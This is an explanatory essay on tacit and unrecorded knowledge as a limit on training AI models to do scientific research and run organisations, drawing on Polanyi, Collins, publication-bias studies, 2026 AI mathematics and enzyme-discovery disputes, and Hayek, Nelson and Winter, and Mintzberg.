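# Tacit knowledge as a limit on training AI to do research and run organisations

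## Tacit knowledge and how AI models are trained

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person shows in what they do but has not stated, or cannot state. Its opposite is explicit knowledge, which someone has set down in words, code, figures or diagrams. The distinction comes from the philosophy of science, and it now matters in practice for artificial intelligence because today's AI models learn mostly from what people have written down. If much of what good researchers and managers know was never written down, models may be unable to learn it from any amount of text. Some people who work on AI think this is a serious limit. Others think the real gap is that models cannot learn on the job, and still others expect models to pick up tacit knowledge from examples and practice, or to manage without it.

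A case from radio astronomy illustrates the knowledge at issue. In 1967 Jocelyn Bell Burnell, then a graduate student at Cambridge, was running a new radio telescope and reading its output by eye, on paper charts that grew by nearly a hundred feet a day. She was looking for scintillating sources, distant objects whose radio signal twinkles. According to her account, *Little Green Men, White Dwarfs or Pulsars?*, the team did not use a computer to analyse the charts at first because they did not yet know how the telescope behaved, and because a person can recognise signals of different character while it is hard to write a program that does so. After a few hundred feet of chart she could tell a scintillating source from interference. Six or eight weeks into the survey she noticed some "scruff" that did not look exactly like either. In remarks quoted by Live Science, she recalled a growing sense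 that she had seen something like it before, from the same part of the sky. She investigated, and the source turned out to be the first known pulsar, a collapsed star that gives off regular radio pulses. A computer program of the time would probably have rejected the scruff as interference.

Part of her reasoning was explicit. The scruff came back at the same sidereal time, meaning whenever the same stars were overhead, as an object in the sky would and a passing car would not. But she made that argument after she had noticed the scruff. She could say what it did not look like, but she gives no rule for how she spotted it among all that paper, and it is not clear that she had one.

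### Polanyi and Collins

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy, wrote of "tacit knowing" in *Personal Knowledge* (1958). In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he started from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". He gave the example that most people can pick out a friend's face from a very large crowd but cannot say how they do it. He also held that informed guesses and hunches are part of exploratory work in science and need not be in a form that can be stated as propositions, according to *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge*, an article on the education website infed.

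Polanyi thought that all knowledge, not just skills that are hard to describe, rests on something tacit. In his view, even the reader of a plain text relies on an ability to make sense of it that is not on the page. The sociologist Harry Collins finds this needlessly mysterious. He says only that strings of letters mean nothing until somebody interprets them.

Collins, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, also argues that Polanyi's one term covers three different things.

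Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could describe if somebody made the effort. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers of the book, Collins says it is tacit "for no deep reason", only because someone is keeping a secret or does not realise what the other person needs to hear. A postdoc may not tell a visitor to leave the sample overnight, because everybody in her laboratory does. A finance director may never write down that one large customer always pays, but always late. Collins found plenty of this knowledge in his early study of how scientists learned to build a new kind of laser.

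Somatic tacit knowledge consists of bodily skills, such as balancing on a bicycle. In a laboratory, it might be the touch a technician uses to guide a glass electrode into a living cell. In a well-known company case, Matsushita (now Panasonic) began work on a home bread machine in 1985 but could not get it to knead properly. Ikuko Tanaka, from the software team, apprenticed herself to the head baker of an Osaka hotel. After imitating him for a time, she noticed that he twisted the dough as he stretched it. A year of trials later, the team had a prototype that did the same.

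Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community. Researchers in a field, for example, share a sense of how strong the evidence must be before they accept a surprising result, and that sense changes as the field does. The baker example also applies to companies. Collins grants that a machine can take over much of what a master baker does, but not the judgement of how far a loaf can fall short and still be acceptable, because other people's expectations set that standard.

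Collins thinks that people can in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, but that they cannot do so with collective knowledge "as far as we can foresee", which he says is not a prophecy. He also stresses that the three kinds usually occur together and feel alike to a newcomer, who needs contact with someone who has the knowledge, whichever kind is missing. Anyone diagnosing an AI system has a similar difficulty, because a failure at a task does not by itself show whether a better manual would have prevented it.

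Collins would not say that a machine knows anything, because machines do not share human social life. Most of the argument about AI is about what a model can do, whether or not that counts as knowing. This focus is consistent with another of his views, that to know something is to know how to do something.

### Five reasons why knowledge is missing from data

Training depends on whether knowledge has left a usable trace in the available data, not on whether anyone could put it into words. Knowledge with no such trace is called unrecorded knowledge. It overlaps with tacit knowledge but is not the same, and it can arise in at least five ways.

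1. **Nobody can state it.** Bell Burnell's eye for an odd trace is of this sort, and so is Polanyi's face.
2. **Nobody troubled to state it.** The postdoc's overnight wait would fit in one line of a protocol. Somebody has to notice that the line is needed.
3. **It is secret.** A chip maker's process settings are very likely in a file somewhere, in full detail, and outsiders cannot have them.
4. **People only spoke it.** Two managers settle in a corridor why a project has to end, and the minutes give only the decision.
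5. **It changes faster than records do.** Which supplier is in trouble this month, or which software update has just broken the analysis, may be out of date before anyone writes it up.

The boundaries between these kinds of knowledge are not sharp. Commoncog, a website on business expertise, describes Collins's relational knowledge as including both what people do not want to make explicit and what they do not know how to, and it is hard to tell someone who has never learned to explain a skill from someone who never could. But the remedies differ. Where nobody took the trouble to write something down, asking or paying people to do so may be enough. Secret knowledge requires permission or a purchase, and knowledge shared only in conversation has to be recorded. Knowledge that goes stale has to be collected continually. Only knowledge that nobody can state raises Polanyi's problem, and whether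 it is a problem at all depends on how the machine learns.

### From written rules to learned weights

Tacit knowledge severely limited the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s. These programs reached conclusions by applying rules of the form "if these conditions hold, conclude this", and people had to write every rule. Engineers interviewed specialists, turned their answers into rules, ran the program, and went back to the specialists when it gave foolish results. The specialists often could not say what they did, or described a textbook method they did not actually follow. People in the field called this problem the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

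In 2014 the economist David Autor named the general obstacle Polanyi's paradox. A programmer has to specify a task's steps, branches and exceptions in advance, so tasks whose steps nobody can spell out are left to people. These include tasks well outside the learned professions. A hotel cleaner treats a soda can on the floor of a guest's room as rubbish but assumes a perfume bottle in the same spot has probably fallen off a shelf, and nobody has a complete list of such rules. Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2024), a former IBM executive who writes about technology, quotes a later passage in which Autor calls the inability to master tasks that need tacit knowledge the Achilles' heel of computing before AI. Autor thinks machine learning gets round the obstacle by inferring the pattern from examples. The rules still remain tacit, because people can rarely read them off from the inside of a trained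 model.

The models now at issue are large language models, which developers train in stages. Training changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output for a given input.

The first stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large corpus. Given the pieces so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece. The training program compares this with the piece that actually follows and computes an error, the loss:

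loss = −Σ log p(next piece | all the pieces before it)

If the model gave the true continuation a probability of one half, that piece adds about 0.7 to the loss (with natural logarithms). If it gave a probability of one in a hundred, the piece adds about 4.6. The program then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss, and repeats this over the whole corpus. Models learn to write grammatical sentences during pretraining, although nobody supplies any rules and most of the people who wrote the corpus could not state the grammar they were following.

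Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, often using the same calculations as the earlier training. To make a model that answers accountants' questions, for example, a developer collects good answers to such questions and trains the model on them.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, each attempt receives a score, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may come from software that tests the model's code or checks its final answer to a mathematical problem, or from people who pick the better of two answers. These people need not explain their choices, so the training can in principle pass on judgement that they could not put into words. But it requires a score, and the true score for a research programme or a company strategy may take years to arrive. Developers then use a proxy,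 a measurable substitute for what they care about, such as citations for scientific worth.

Once training is over, a model's weights usually stay fixed. A model in use can take account of new facts only through its context window, the limited amount of text it can consider at one time, which holds the user's instructions, any documents, and the conversation so far. The model can do a lot with that text, but it keeps nothing from it once the text is gone, unless someone has saved notes to feed back in or trains the model again. A model with fixed weights therefore doesn't change with experience the way a person does over six months in a job. Lasting improvement from experience gained while a system is in use is called continual learning.

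### What a learner from examples needs

A model that learns from examples doesn't need the explicit rules that an expert system needed, but its examples must include the situation, the choice and the outcome. Most of the dispute about tacit knowledge and AI is about this requirement.

Suppose a manager handles a hundred refund requests that look identical in the company's database, and grants sixty. On the telephone she can hear which customers are about to leave, but she could not say what she hears. A model trained on the database to predict her decisions can do no better than put the chance of a refund at 60 per cent every time. Its average log loss would be 0.67, compared with 0.69 for predicting 50 per cent every time. A million more such rows would not improve its predictions, because none of them would record what she hears. Recordings of the calls might well improve them, even if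 she never explained how she decides.

The obstacle here is that the records leave out the situation the manager faced, not that her rule is unstated. Missing outcomes cause a different problem. A model trained only on situations and choices can learn to imitate the manager, including her mistakes. If the database also shows which customers stayed, the model has some evidence about which of her decisions were good. Even then, the database doesn't show whether a customer she refused would have stayed with a refund. Reinforcement learning can fill that gap where both options are easy to try, but a laboratory with money for only one large experiment cannot try both.

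The five reasons therefore do not matter equally. Knowledge that nobody can state seems the deepest philosophically, but it may do the least harm to a model that learns from examples, provided that the expert's choices and their circumstances are recorded. The examples themselves can be missing when people keep knowledge secret, share it only in conversation or neglect to write it down, none of which Collins would count as a deep reason. A corpus as large as those used in pretraining may still contain the missing knowledge elsewhere. For example, other people have written a great deal about how customers sound before they leave. How often this helps a model in practice is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between refunds and physics.

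### Research taste and experimental design

Research taste is the ability to judge, before the results are known, which questions, experiments and methods are worth pursuing. It has two parts: choosing a problem, which some AI researchers call strategic taste, and choosing how to attack it, which they call tactical taste. A researcher can be good at one and poor at the other, and some ingenious experimenters spend their careers on questions that lead nowhere. Polanyi's earlier account of tacit knowledge included the grasp of a problem, the sense of how to approach it and the premonition of where a discovery might lead. Taste matters in AI research partly because computing time is scarce, and a researcher who picks better experiments learns more from the same budget.

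Experimental design is deciding what to vary, measure and control so that a result can settle a question. More of this is explicit, because textbooks explain control groups and sample sizes, and a model can read them. Textbooks help less with applying these ideas to a particular organism or dataset. The geneticist Evelyn Witkin recalls, on the website of the Exploratorium, a science museum in San Francisco, that Barbara McClintock, who worked on maize chromosomes, once thought she had spotted a pattern of pairs among spots. About ten minutes after leaving, McClintock phoned to say to forget it. She had tested herself and found that anyone who looks for pairs among random spots of different sizes will see them if the two spots can be any distance apart.

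Witkin says that McClintock knew every detail of her maize plants and planned experiments almost as if she were handling the chromosomes. The principle behind the telephone call is that a researcher should find out how often chance alone produces a pattern before believing in it. That is easy to state, but it is harder to write down how she knew to doubt this particular pattern, which she had just seen herself.

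## The case that published science leaves out how research is done

A paper would not normally include McClintock's reason for doubting her own pattern, or many of the more ordinary things a researcher needs to know. A scientific article reports findings, with enough about the method for other specialists to judge them. It seldom explains how the researchers chose the question, what they tried first, or which instrument has to warm up for an hour before its readings are reliable. If this is right, a model trained on articles learns what scientists have concluded but very little about how they reached those conclusions.

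### Publications, grey literature and living memory

In *Can AI Make Scientific Breakthroughs?*, Georgescu, a physicist who studies the history of computational physics, and Narayanamurti, an emeritus professor at Harvard, compare scientific knowledge to an iceberg. The tip is publications, of which the database Dimensions indexes about 170 million, going back to the seventeenth century. Just under the water is grey literature, such as laboratory notebooks, technical reports, manuals and logs. These documents are hard to find, and nobody knows how many exist. The deepest layer is living memory, which is unwritten and passes between people who work together.

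AI developers do not have all of the published literature either. Only about 35 per cent of the publications in the Dimensions database are open access. Including those from publishers that have announced deals with AI companies raises the share to a little under half, although copies of paywalled articles also circulate online.

Much of the deepest layer that Georgescu and Narayanamurti describe is knowledge of failure. Scientists write and tidy their articles after the event, and almost never describe the dead ends. The people who were there remember what didn't work, and a newcomer hears about it from a technician over lunch or from another researcher over a beer at a conference. When a postdoc leaves or a technician retires, the lab loses some of that knowledge. The essay proposes training one model only on what worked in a field and another on the failures as well, then giving both the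 same test. Georgescu and Narayanamurti do not claim to know how serious the gap will be. They also think people could record a good deal of this knowledge, such as the reasons for a design choice that nobody bothered to write down.

Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) go further in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*. Their running example is the search for solid electrolytes, materials that would carry ions through a battery without a liquid. Experienced researchers in that field know which published recipes keep producing an unwanted second material, which conductivity measurements reflect the shape of the sample rather than the substance itself, and which families of candidates several groups have tried and quietly dropped. The literature gives a model the recipes and measurements but not these warnings. Letting the model search for papers while it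 works does not solve the problem, because a search can only find what somebody has written.

Bisht and colleagues also think that a model trained on published work absorbs the consensus of a field and will tend to dismiss results that contradict it. They cite Dan Shechtman, who in 1982 saw a diffraction pattern with five-fold symmetry, which crystallographers considered impossible in a periodic crystal. He won a Nobel prize for it 29 years later. They say a statistical model would probably have rejected the result. That may be right, but Shechtman's fellow scientists were hostile to the finding for years even though they had the craft knowledge that a model lacks, so the example is better evidence that consensus is powerful than that papers leave something out.

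### Judgements formed in conversation

Collins and the computer scientist Simon Thorne extend his account of tacit knowledge to language models in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (2026), where they ask how scientists decide what to ignore. They draw on a 2014 survey in which Collins sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a university physics professor. The paper attacked the standard way of detecting the waves, which uses instruments that send light through a vacuum. One physicist replied that it was professionally done and that its author clearly knew how to write a scientific paper. But the respondents recognised it as fringe work and chose not to follow it up.

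Their reasons included the style, the unfamiliar journal and author, the author's thin record, and a circle of people who mostly cited one another. They also felt that the time for attacks on relativity had passed. Collins and Thorne argue that physicists pick up such judgements mainly by talking to one another in small, closed groups. Language models are not included in these conversations, which Collins and Thorne argue matter most when a line of research is new.

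Several of these reasons are less private than the argument implies. A model with a search tool can find out what else an author has published and who cites the journal. Collins and Thorne concede that a model might hit on similar criteria from written sources alone. They object that new ideas are by definition rare in the literature, so a filter based on its statistics would reject good ones along with bad. Physicists know about this risk, and one respondent mentioned the danger of "missing an unknown Einstein". Because Joseph Weber had earned their respect, physicists gave some attention to his claim that his own type of detector was far more sensitive than anyone had believed. The survey shows how physicists made one such decision, but it doesn't show that a model would have decided worse.

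Collins and Thorne expect that giving a model recordings of expert talk would not make up for what papers leave out, unless it also had something like the ordered exposure of a scientific education. They base this on Collins's own experience. He spent 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists and reports that he still lacked something they had, which he attributes to never having trained in physics as a whole. Scott Young, who blogs about learning, suspects that students in a good laboratory learn research taste by watching how their adviser reacts to ideas and results, even when the adviser gives no reasons.

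Collins and Thorne think some sciences depend less on talk among researchers at the frontier. In what they call hypernormal science, researchers agree so thoroughly on procedures that progress consists of solving large numbers of set puzzles. They give molecular biology as an example and see no reason machines should not contribute to it.

### Laboratories, weapons designers and lost colleagues

The best-known evidence that people need more than papers to repeat a piece of research comes from Collins's study of the TEA laser, a high-voltage pulsed gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. For *The TEA Set* (1974), he interviewed scientists at laboratories, most of them British, that were trying to build the laser, and traced where each had got its information. No laboratory succeeded using written sources alone, or with the help of a go-between who had not built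 a working laser himself. Some failed even with help from someone who had. One scientist told him that a published article is enough to show that you have done something but "never enough to enable anyone else to do it".

Collins and Thorne explain that one missing piece was the need for a short lead between the laser's top electrode and a capacitor. The circuit diagram showed the two joined, but the capacitor was heavy and about the size of a car battery, so a newcomer would naturally stand it on the bench. The lead was then too long, its inductance (its resistance to a sudden change of current) was too high, and the laser did not work. Groups that had copied a working machine hung the capacitor upside down in a frame just above the electrode. This kept the lead short, so they could succeed even if they didn't know why the position mattered.

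Scientists later understood the role of inductance and wrote it down, so this was what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge. Collins and Thorne argue that new work keeps producing more of it. Someone building a TEA laser today can read about lead length, but someone copying an apparatus that first worked last month may be in the same position as the builders of the early 1970s. The study covers one device and a few laboratories, and the laboratories with good personal contacts may have been better in other ways too. Still, the failures with an experienced helper are hard to explain if written instructions were enough.

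In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi concluded that if a whole generation stopped designing and testing nuclear weapons, part of the knowledge would disappear, and their successors would have to reinvent it with only partial help from written records. They interviewed designers from the American weapons laboratories and studied the history of how the bomb spread. The designers described a judgement that took years to acquire, above all about how far to trust a computer's prediction, and that younger people learned by working beside older ones.

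Their historical evidence is that later programmes were not much faster than the first. The Manhattan Project took about three years. The Soviet Union took four, from 1945 to 1949, despite having detailed information from spies, and Britain took more than five, although some of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. But these countries also had to produce the nuclear material, usually with fewer resources, so missing know-how cannot explain all of the delay. An exercise in the 1960s also points the other way. The Livermore laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from open literature, and its experts judged the result credible. Nobody built the bomb, so the exercise tested reading and calculation more than craft.

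*Superstar Extinction* (2010), by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang, measures the loss, which neither of the previous two studies does. It compared the co-authors of 112 eminent life scientists who died while still active with similar co-authors of eminent scientists who had not died. After the death, the bereaved co-authors' output, weighted by journal standing, fell by 5 to 8 per cent and did not recover. It fell more for those who worked on topics close to the dead scientist's.

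The dead scientists' papers were still available, so the co-authors must have lost something the papers did not contain. It may have been ideas and judgement, as Azoulay and colleagues think, but a collaborator also supplies labour and equipment, and the study cannot fully separate these. The loss was also fairly small. In a later study with Christian Fons-Rosen, Azoulay and Graff Zivin found that outsiders moved into a dead scientist's field and wrote a disproportionate share of its highly cited papers. Scientists who work closely with a leader evidently learn things that papers don't teach, but they may also pick up some of the leader's blind spots.

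All this evidence is about human readers, who read a few hundred papers a year. A model is trained on a far wider range of text than any laser builder of 1972 had read, and might well predict that a long lead would cause trouble in a fast high-voltage circuit. Researchers have tested whether models can supply steps that papers omit but the accompanying code contains.

### What missing failures do to a learner

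Publication bias means that successful or positive results are published more often than failures. For example, chemists might try two kinds of experiment and publish only the successes.

| | Kind A | Kind B |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments run | 100 | 900 |
| Successes (published) | 30 | 30 |
| Failures (unpublished) | 70 | 870 |
| True success rate | 30% | 3.3% |

Experiments of kind A succeed nine times as often as those of kind B, but a reader of the journals cannot tell, because the journals report 30 successes of each and leave out the number of attempts. A model that proposed new experiments in the proportions it had read about would choose A half the time and succeed about 17 times in 100, whereas always choosing A would have produced 30 successes. Reading ten times as many journals of the same kind would not help, because they would report 300 successes of each and still omit the number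 of attempts.

Even a partial archive of failures would help. Suppose that laboratories deposit one failure in ten, whatever its kind, which gives 7 failures of A and 87 of B. Nobody could work out the true success rates without knowing that fraction, but B would still show about twelve times as many failures per success as A, the same ratio as in the full record. This comparison would be unreliable if chemists were more willing to report one kind of failure than the other.

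In chemistry, the bias of published results towards success makes models trained on them less accurate. Bisht and colleagues describe work by Strieth-Kalthoff and colleagues (2022), who trained models to predict how well a reaction would turn out, using between 37,000 and 190,000 published reactions for each of four reaction types. None of the models was useful. The correlation between predicted and actual outcomes was below 0.5, and the average error was at least 15 per cent, compared with roughly 5 per cent for models trained on experiments that chemists had varied systematically. When the researchers skewed their training data towards successes, as the published record is, the correlation fell from 0.78 to 0.49.

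The published data lacked variety as well as failures, because chemists repeat what works. In one reaction type, almost 45,000 of 75,600 recorded reactions used the same reagent, and copying that imbalance raised the prediction error by about 30 per cent. A few thousand varied examples improved the predictions substantially.

In 2016 Raccuglia and colleagues trained a model on unpublished failed syntheses from their laboratory's archive. The model then chose conditions for making new vanadium selenite compounds better than experienced chemists did. Bisht and colleagues rightly cite this as proof of what publication leaves out. But it also counts against the other half of their case, about craft knowledge, because the chemists had that knowledge and the model still beat them using old notebook entries. Those failures were recorded explicitly in grey literature, but nobody had collected them.

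Computer-generated failures can also be useful for training. Toniato and colleagues (2025) started with a model that had been trained on about 396,000 reactions from patents and got 52.9 per cent of a particular family of reactions right. Reinforcement learning with 22 real successes and 748 computer-generated failures raised this to 58.6 per cent. Fine-tuning on the 22 successes alone gave 54.9 per cent, which the researchers did not count as an improvement. With 220 successes, fine-tuning did better than reinforcement learning. Failures seem to be most useful when successes are scarce, as they often are in new research.

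These were specialised chemistry models, whereas a general language model may draw on textbooks, theses and online complaints that mention what goes wrong. Bisht and colleagues infer that a model trained only on successes cannot learn when to abandon a hypothesis. They rely on an experiment by Ding and Li (2025), in which language models in simulated research extended known results but missed anomalies that should have made them give up an idea. The experiment did not show that a lack of failures in the training data caused this weakness. Journal decisions, which some researchers now use to train models, would fill only part of the gap, because they cover rejected papers but not experiments that nobody wrote up.

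### The mathematics results of October 2026

Georgescu and Narayanamurti write that the automation of research "has not yet produced any major breakthroughs", which they attribute partly to the missing layers. The most recent AI successes they mention are solutions to some of the problems compiled by the mathematician Paul Erdős. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a far larger body of work from an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company posed about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took the equivalent of roughly three hours of thinking by its ChatGPT Pro service. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists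 claims including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in theoretical computer science, and an answer to a problem about operator algebras that had been open since the 1940s.

Within a day, on 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to the website Retraction Watch, as cited in Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with finding the error, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that its own audit caught the problems.

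The stronger evidence is the proofs written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, about a third of the October results came with formal proofs. By late November, Infobae, citing OpenAI's repository, reported that about 42 per cent of the main results had one. Human readers have to check the rest. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the proofs to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

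People still have work to do after a proof passes a check in Lean. On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then found that the Lean code did not match the written paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, but a different one from the paper's. On 26 October OpenAI claimed further results, including a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how fast algorithms can be. According to Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката*, its models put that disproof into Lean within a day, and three specialists will lead an outside check. The company has withheld a 1,147-page proof in quantum field theory while a committee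 of physicists examines it.

Outsiders have not confirmed all of the October release, and its quality is uneven. But a computer-checked proof is unlikely to contain a logical error, and the main remaining doubt is whether the formal statement matches the original problem. It would take an unlikely series of mistakes for all of the large claims to fail. The blanket claim that AI has made no major discovery no longer looks tenable for mathematics.

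Georgescu and Narayanamurti anticipated part of this by calling mathematics an apparent exception. They suggest that AI does well there because mathematicians write down and formalise more of their work than other scientists do. Recent events support their view that the mathematical record is more complete. In November, Axiom Math announced that it had used AI to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, a proof spread over tens of thousands of pages that no single person had fully understood. Axiom says it found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable, and Quanta Magazine reports that independent experts are satisfied with the company's formalisations.

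Bisht and colleagues also set mathematics apart, but for a different reason. A proof assistant (software such as Lean) can check an AI system's proof within seconds, whereas an attempt to make a new material can take months and give a result that somebody still has to interpret. If the advantage of mathematics comes from good records, chemists and biologists could get similar results by writing more down. If it comes from quick checking, better records would help them less, and AI should do well in any field with a fast and reliable test, even a poorly documented one. The results in mathematics don't show which explanation is right, because mathematics has both good records and quick checks.

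Mathematicians have unwritten knowledge too, and it is missing from some recent results found with AI. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) reports remarks by the mathematician Terence Tao after people using an AI model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in July. Anyone can verify the counterexample with a short calculation, but presented that way it looked to Tao like a "massive miracle", and he wrote an explanation of it as an exercise for himself. He has noticed that such results often come from people who cannot answer questions about them or give a talk, and that fewer seminars and collaborations follow. If he is right, a model can prove a theorem without the understanding that lets mathematicians teach it and build on it. That is a real loss, but it does not prevent the model from making the discovery.

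The release also bears on research taste. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. They suggested that the model had posed the questions itself. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this. Sutherland wants the company to also publish the problems its model failed to solve, which OpenAI says number in the thousands. Without them, readers of the 722 manuscripts, like readers of the chemistry journals, see only the successes and have no list of the kinds of problem the model failed to solve.

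### The enzyme dispute

A test closer to laboratory work comes from biology. On 23 September 2026 Anthropic said that its AI model Claude had found an unknown enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic's scientists had given Claude five examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and told it to look for interesting new ones in enormous databases of genetic sequences. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that some 950 AI agents, which can plan and carry out tasks on their own, worked for 21 hours and picked out about 3,500 candidates. The search narrowed these to 20, and one agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme. Anthropic credited Claude with "the first steps of a biological discovery on its own".

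Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had been studying the same system for four years. *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times article republished in The Irish Times, reports that he first came across the enzymes in 2022 and that a company he advised filed a patent covering them in 2023. His group had not published its findings, but it had used Claude for years to write code and draft text, and Mestre had shown the model drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about the system. He fears that Anthropic used this material to train later versions.

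Anthropic replied that it does not train Claude on users' conversations, that its biologists have no access to them, and that it knew of no published description of the system. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that Anthropic had acknowledged earlier work on the enzyme and claimed only the discovery of the repeating pattern beside it. Mestre says his group had found that pattern more than a year before. He adds that the system is rare, that its RNA genes are hard to tell from random sequence, and that Claude used the same 2022 experiment his group had used to identify those genes. The shared use of that experiment proves little, since both were looking for the RNA that such viruses make and the experiment had recorded it. Mestre concedes that "coincidences happen", and there is no established evidence that his work reached the model. Two mathematicians working on the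 Navier–Stokes problem have made a similar accusation against OpenAI, which denies it.

The two accounts differ on whether the discovery required unpublished knowledge. If Claude worked independently, it needed none of what the Copenhagen group knew, because the sequences were in databases and a fast search could replace years of familiarity with the enzymes. If the drafts did reach it, the discovery depended on knowledge that journals lack, which Claude got because scientists had typed it into a chat window. Either way, the literature was years behind the specialists. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco who had discussed the enzymes with Mestre for years, said that many people in the field knew about them.

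Outside scientists called the discovery early and incremental, and nobody has yet shown what the system does. Searching sequence databases for relatives of a known enzyme is close to the puzzle-solving that Collins and Thorne would expect a machine to manage. Finding out what the enzyme does takes bench experiments, where the craft knowledge that Bisht and colleagues describe should matter more. Anthropic has not described the exact prompts it used, and Mestre says that nobody can settle where Claude's idea came from without a closer look at what the agents did.

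## The case that running an organisation depends on unrecorded knowledge

Companies publish even less about how they work than laboratories do. A new head of a manufacturing firm can read the accounts, the contracts and the organisation chart in a week. She will not learn from them that the production manager meets his delivery dates and the sales director does not, or that the largest customer complains about every price rise but has never left because of one. Company rules may require two signatures on a large purchase, when in practice the second person signs without checking. Eight months into a new product, the monthly report may still list it as on schedule, while she suspects it is failing because the engineers no longer mention it at lunch.

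She could explain most of this to a successor, so it is largely what Collins calls relational knowledge. But nobody writes it down. Some of it would be embarrassing on paper, and much will be out of date within a year. Economists and management researchers argued that businesses depend on such knowledge long before anyone thought of training an AI model on company files.

### Knowledge of time and place

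The economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) argued against central planning in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, saying that no planner could have the knowledge it requires. A group of well-chosen experts might master scientific knowledge, by which he meant knowledge of general rules, but not "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", because each person has only a piece of it. For example, one person knows that a machine is standing idle, and another knows that a cargo ship is about to sail half empty.

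Hayek also explained why people could not report all this to the centre. Compiling statistics means lumping together things that differ in location and quality, and a decision may depend on those differences. A planner might know how much steel a country holds but not that the steel nearest a planned bridge is the wrong grade. Circumstances also change daily. Hayek pointed out that firms with the same technical facilities produce at very different costs, and that keeping costs down takes much of a manager's energy. He wanted to leave such decisions to the "man on the spot".

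This argument applies only partly to AI. It counts against a model that learned about the economy from a fixed corpus and then runs companies from a distance. A copy of the model working inside one company, with access to its stock records and messages, is much closer to being on the spot. Hayek also thought people can act sensibly on very little information. When tin becomes scarce, its users don't need to know why, because the higher price is enough to make them economise. But the head of a company can't tell from market prices which of two departments is exaggerating its needs.

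### Routines and unofficial rules

Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter (1982), in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, argued that a company keeps its knowledge of how to do things mainly in routines, the patterns of work that employees repeat. They wrote that "organizations remember by doing". An employee responds to messages. Some are written orders, but a half-built car arriving at her place on the line is also a message, and so is the last working day of the month. She knows what each one calls for, and by doing it she usually sends a message to somebody else. Nobody needs to understand the whole process. Nelson and Winter concluded that a full written account of a company's methods was unnecessary, and also impossible because much of what its members know is tacit.

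The official rules are a poor guide to these routines. In one of Nelson and Winter's examples, the working day runs from nine to five but little gets done before 9.30 or after 4.45. Staff may routinely miss deadlines by weeks, and decide what to do first by how much panic or fury they detect in a request. Their colleagues allow for this, so if some people suddenly began to follow the official rules, they would disrupt everyone else's work. Words such as "promptly" or "too hot" can also mean something different in each firm.

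Routines also serve as a truce between people with conflicting interests, who seldom spell out its terms. An outsider may suggest what looks like an easy improvement, not knowing that insiders avoid it because it would reopen an old quarrel about who controls what. An AI system could do the same even after reading every procedure in the company.

However, Nelson and Winter treated tacitness as a matter of degree, and thought people could explain much more when they had a strong reason to. In a few emergencies, for example, instructors have used the radio to help someone who could not fly land a small plane. Nelson and Winter also counted files and equipment as part of a company's memory. Many of the messages they described now pass through software that keeps a copy.

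### How chief executives get their information

As a doctoral student at MIT, Henry Mintzberg studied what managers do. In *The Manager's Job*, he recalls a conference at which impressive people discussed what the computer would mean for managers for two days without making progress. They all worked with managers, and some were managers themselves, but they had no explicit account of managerial work. Mintzberg used a stopwatch to observe five chief executives for a week each. They ran a consulting firm, a hospital, a school system, a technology company and a consumer goods manufacturer.

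According to OpenStax's *What do managers do to help organizations achieve top performance?*, a textbook chapter, these executives averaged 36 written and 16 spoken contacts a day, almost all on different matters, and most took less than nine minutes. Talking still took up 78 per cent of their time, Mintzberg reported in *The Nature of Managerial Work* (1973). They valued gossip and speculation because these were current, and showed little interest in routine reports. In *Managerial Work* (1971), he wrote that management scientists had poor access to a manager's information, "most of which is never documented". He also saw that this made delegation hard, because a manager who hands over a task has to pass on everything relevant she has picked up in conversation. Anyone who gives a task to an AI system also has to pass on this kind of undocumented information.

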